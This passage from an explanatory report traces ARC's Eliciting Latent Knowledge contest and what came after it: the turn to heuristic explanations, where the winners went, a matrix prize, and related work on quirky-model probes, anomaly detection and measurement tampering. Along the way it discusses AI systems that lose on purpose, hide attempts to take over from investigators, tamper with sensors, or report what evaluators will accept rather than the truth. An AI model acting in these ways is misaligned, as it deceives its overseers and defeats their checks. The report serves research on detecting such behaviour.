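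Christiano described ARC's program as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and he thought this was very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, so that if training can produce a capable network, a similar process can find an explanation of what the network does. He thought the second was less likely than not to be true.

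Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Xu's estimate of one in three was higher, but it was for solving ELK in the worst case, not for explaining real trained models before a deadline, so the difference doesn't directly measure lost confidence. Christiano still considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup in case ordinary safety methods failed, and he put the chance of them failing before AI became broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If ARC's approach was going to fail, he thought there was a good chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

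### Is ELK still the goal?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still presents ELK as its broader agenda, but it no longer works on the problem in the form it gave to entrants. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* said that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. In mid-2026, ARC said on its website that it was working on outperforming random sampling, and it called mechanistic explanations the most promising approach to the research agenda set out in that report.

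Someone who visited ARC in 2025 and wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to translate into experiments on current models. The new program is much easier to test, but it is less directly connected to ELK's vault example, because the estimator would produce only numbers, while ELK's reporter was supposed to answer questions in human terms.

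Christiano explained the difference to a reader who asked about chess programs. If a program decided to lose, ARC's method would never output a statement that it wasn't trying. But the method would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes the program play badly. Similarly, developers could ask how likely it is that investigating an incident would uncover something terribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply when an AI starts trying to take over.

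This would not be enough if the AI could hide its actions from any investigation. Christiano thought that good answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wanted, but that ARC would eventually need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. This is the problem of the diamond and the camera. He said ARC had not spent much time on it recently because ARC first had to find out whether it could explain a network at all.

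## Did ARC's change of direction cost it the entrants' interest?

The change of direction probably lost the Alignment Research Center (ARC) little of the entrants' interest. Most of the winners whose later work can be dated had turned to something else before November 2022, when ARC released its paper on heuristic arguments. Only one winner, Jacob Hilton, is known to have later worked on heuristic arguments. But ARC never had room for more than a few researchers, and it was advertising for mathematicians when experiments on language models became the usual way to study eliciting latent knowledge.

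### Hilton's path to ARC

The Alignment Research Center awarded Hilton $10,000 for a proposal of his own and another $5,000 for one he wrote with Holly Mandel. ARC lists him under the strategy of penalizing a reporter for depending on too many parts of the predictor.

Jacob Hilton already had research experience. The MATS mentoring program's profile, *Jacob Hilton*, lists a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and work at OpenAI on scaling laws, interpretability and training from human feedback. On 17 January 2022, three days after the cutoff for the first round, he posted an essay about making language models truthful as practice for aligning more capable AI. In March he asked for research on checking whether models' statements are accurate. In October he was still publishing with OpenAI colleagues, on what happens when a system is optimized too hard against an imperfect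 model of what people want.

By June 2023 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, which he wrote with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, lists him as one of three permanent members of its theory team. He later became ARC's executive director, and he stayed on as vice president of research when Christiano returned to the director's job in 2026.

By the time Hilton joined ARC, the team had already changed direction and spent "the last year or so" mostly on heuristic arguments. He didn't publicly pursue his contest strategy there. In October 2024 he wrote the overview in which ARC set aside most of the approaches in the ELK report. Those approaches had included a penalty on which parts of the predictor a reporter uses, the idea his own entry tried to improve.

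### Did any other winner follow?

Beth Barnes also worked at ARC, but on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which was the job of a separate evaluations team. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page lists her posts on these tests of GPT-4 and Claude.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the 2022 paper by Christiano, Xu and Eric Neyman, cites one winner, Abram Demski. It cites his 2012 paper on assigning probabilities to statements of logic as an example of a different approach. Hilton's 2024 overview thanks five people, none of them winners. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer.

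Other winners may have visited, since the theory team had up to three temporary members at a time in 2023 and the hiring post doesn't name them.

ARC was looking for only one or two researchers when the contest opened. One of the 34 winners is now among the four full-time researchers who work with Christiano. Most of the others could never have had a job there, so their absence from the staff list doesn't show that they lost interest.

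### When did the entrants stop?

The last dated work by any winner on a submitted strategy was Hoagy Cunningham's second post on note-taking, published on 30 April 2022. Sam Marks had posted about the uses of an ELK solution three days earlier. That summer, Marks joined MATS and Cunningham began rebuilding a game-playing system. By September, Nicholas Schiefer had co-written an Anthropic paper on superposition.

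ARC's paper came out in November, more than six months after Cunningham's post, so it can't have driven away people who had left by July. ARC probably changed its focus around the middle of 2022, judging by its June 2023 hiring post, but that was still later than the entrants' last posts.

Counting posts about ELK year by year would be a better test. The LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong has a tag index that gives a total of 128 posts on the subject, but no dates. The votes and comments on ARC's own posts are a rougher guide to how readers responded. GreaterWrong and Hilton's list of posts give these figures:

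| Subject of ARC's post | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ELK report | December 2021 | 231 | 90 |
| Prizes for two matrix problems | May 2023 | 164 | 52 |
| Hiring theoretical researchers | June 2023 | 126 | 12 |
| Surprise accounting | June 2024 | 156 | 11 |
| Backdoors | September 2024 | 104 | 2 |
| Estimating rare outputs | October 2024 | 50 | 0 |
| Overview of ARC's research | October 2024 | 121 | 12 |

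The four posts from 2024 average 108 points, a little under half the ELK report's score, but only about six comments. People kept reading and approving of ARC's work long after they had mostly stopped discussing it. The 2023 prize post, which gave readers a task, was an exception and drew more discussion. These figures cover all readers, not just entrants, and the ELK report had the advantage of a contest built around it.

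### Why did they stop?

Hardly any entrants have explained publicly why they stopped, and no winner is known to have blamed heuristic explanations. There are at least five other possible reasons, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The new work needed more mathematics | Winners with mathematical training would follow ARC | Hilton did, Marks didn't |
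| The prize money ended | Work would stop soon after the deadline and resume for new prizes | It mostly stopped within ten weeks; no listed winner took a 2023 prize |
| The counterexamples persuaded people | Entrants would concede and drop their strategies | Several admitted serious weaknesses |
| Language models made experiments possible | Winners would return to the subject with new methods | Five did |
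| Entrants took jobs elsewhere | Their subjects would follow their employers' | Three went into interpretability |

ARC did start to need more mathematics. In its 2023 hiring post, it asked for a stronger theoretical background than it had in the previous round, and described a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Candidates didn't need experience in AI alignment.

The 2022 paper illustrates the change. In one example, it estimates the chance that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers, treating the two sides as if they were unrelated. For n = 4, the first estimate is 2.8%. For n = 3, the method predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, which is wrong, and correcting it takes an algebraic identity that generates new solutions from old ones. Someone who had enjoyed thinking about robbers and fake screens might well have lost interest in work this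 mathematical.

Difficulty may have put off some entrants, but it doesn't explain the best-documented case, that of Marks. He was finishing a doctorate in number theory and could presumably have followed the argument, but he chose to study language models instead.

The end of the prizes fits the dates better than the change of direction does. One prospective entrant commented on the Alignment Research Center's call for proposals that, with a firm deadline the following Friday, "I might try to find a way to squeeze it in". People who fit a project around other commitments for a few weeks usually stop working on it when the contest ends, whatever the organizer does next.

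The counterexamples may also have led entrants to move on. One reader of the results called the whole class of methods that assume nothing in advance about the model's structure "an interesting dead end". The anonymous winner P withdrew a defense of one proposal, and Cunningham accepted that hidden messages were the main flaw in the note-taking strategy. None of the three said this was why they moved on.

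Contrast-consistent search, the method several winners later took up, didn't appear until December 2022, so experiments on language models can't explain why people stopped in the spring of that year. But they help explain why those who returned to the subject didn't return to ARC. Anyone with a modest budget could now train a probe and get a result in a few days, while ARC was offering unsolved problems in mathematics.

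### A second prize

ARC offered prizes again in May 2023, this time for solving purely mathematical problems. The problems arose because ARC wanted its heuristic estimator never to give a negative estimate for a sum of squares.

That is harder than it sounds. Suppose three quantities each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first and second have a correlation of 0.9, and so do the second and third. Nobody has measured the correlation between the first and third, so an estimator might presume that it is 0. Now take the first quantity, subtract the second and add the third. The estimated average of the square of the result is

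3 − (2 × 0.9) − (2 × 0.9) + (2 × 0) = −0.6

A square can't have a negative average, so the presumption was impossible. Filling the gap with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives 1.02, which is fine. ARC wanted a fast way to fill such gaps in very large tables without ever producing an impossible result.

Nobody won the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matrix completion prize in full. *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial awards of $500 each, to Elad Hazan, to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos, and to Shalev Ben-David. None of the four is on ARC's list of ELK winners. This doesn't prove that ELK entrants stayed away, because some may have tried and won nothing.

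The failure helped ARC conclude that the property was probably too much to ask of a fast estimator. In a related result, Neyman proved that no fast estimator can meet ARC's other requirements and also respect every proof that a quantity is never negative, unless P = PP, which would imply P = NP. ARC settled for a weaker rule that allows the estimator to have impossible implications, as long as it corrects each one when someone points it out with a proof.

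ARC had wanted a solution to the matrix problems whose running time grew with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra decimal place would add a fixed amount of work. It guessed that a slower solution might exist, with a polynomial dependence on precision, where each extra place multiplies the work. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, January 2024) presented solutions of this slower kind. Rico Angell isn't on the list of ELK winners either. ARC's new direction could evidently attract outside work, though from different people.

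### Who took up the problem instead?

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, started its own ELK project. Its best-known experiment is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). They trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether a probe could still find the right answer in a model's activations when the model gave the wrong one.

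It usually could, especially in the middle layers. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the model scored, say, 0.95 without Bob and 0.15 with him, the probe would score about 0.86 with him. On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75%.

This is close to ARC's hope that a reporter trained on easy cases would stay honest on hard ones, and 75% is encouraging. But the researchers knew all the answers and had trained the models to give wrong ones when one particular word appeared in the context. A model that has just learned to answer like Bob may well work out the correct answer first and then change it, which would make the truth easy to find in the middle layers. ARC's predictor might not store what happened to the diamond in such an accessible form.

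Mallen and colleagues also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, which picked out the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this much more widely in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the method might be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but not where they are dangerous. Their detectors look for statistical differences from normal activations and don't use heuristic explanations, so the failures don't test ARC's version.

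Redwood Research worked on sensor tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four sets of text examples in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an event happened. When every measurement is positive, the detector has to determine whether the event really happened or something interfered with the measurements. This is the SmartVault problem with text instead of a camera. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but left considerable room for improvement.

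One of the Redwood coauthors, Nate Thomas, won a prize in the contest with Barnes. Another, Buck Shlegeris, now sits on the Alignment Research Center's board.

Theorists outside ARC also kept working on eliciting latent knowledge. None of the five people who proved the 2026 impossibility theorem is on ARC's list of winners. Friedl and colleagues thought the field still lacked an exact statement of the problem, so they wrote one using causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what and who can observe it.

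In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so although developers can reward correct answers about the temperature, their feedback on sunshine can't depend on whether the sun was out. If the wind gauge jams at zero, an AI whose answers are checked against a second weather station does best by ignoring the gauge and estimating the wind from the other readings. To do that, it has to understand how measurements relate to the weather, so it may well have a good idea of whether the sun was out too. But training still hasn't given it a reason to report that rather than whatever its evaluators would accept.

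This problem can arise even when the AI has no private information. A drone can send all its laser scans to its operator, but an operator who can't read them can't tell the shape of an object ahead from them.

Their theorem doesn't rule out the quirky-model probes, which read activations instead of judging behavior.

### Two bets on 2026

In about October 2022, two researchers opened questions about ELK on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Leo Gao, a mentor on the post about Demski's strategy, asked *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, and traders put the chance at 74%. Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student at New York University, asked whether he would judge by the same date that research on ELK had produced an important result, and traders put the chance at 31%. Both figures date from before the questions closed, so they don't show how Gao and Pfau resolved them.

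Gao's rules make a "yes" likely. He would answer "no" if someone solved the worst case in a practical way, if ELK turned out to be easy or unnecessary even for superhuman AI, or if researchers moved to a much simpler subproblem that proved to be the real difficulty. The first two haven't happened. A commenter asked whether mechanistic anomaly detection might count as the third, but that problem is also unsolved, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Gao would still answer "yes" if ELK became part of a more general problem, and ARC's search for explanations can fairly be described as such a problem.

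Pfau's question is harder to judge because it depends on what he considers important. He planned to consult people such as Christiano or Hilton. He wrote that beating existing methods on the ELK benchmark he was then building would very likely not be enough for a "yes", but that a refined version of an existing proposal that solved the problem very likely would be. The results with quirky models look more like beating existing methods than solving the problem. Pfau was still posting about ELK in February 2024, when he wrote about auditing language models by searching for counterfactual inputs. By May 2025 he was working on debate between AI systems.
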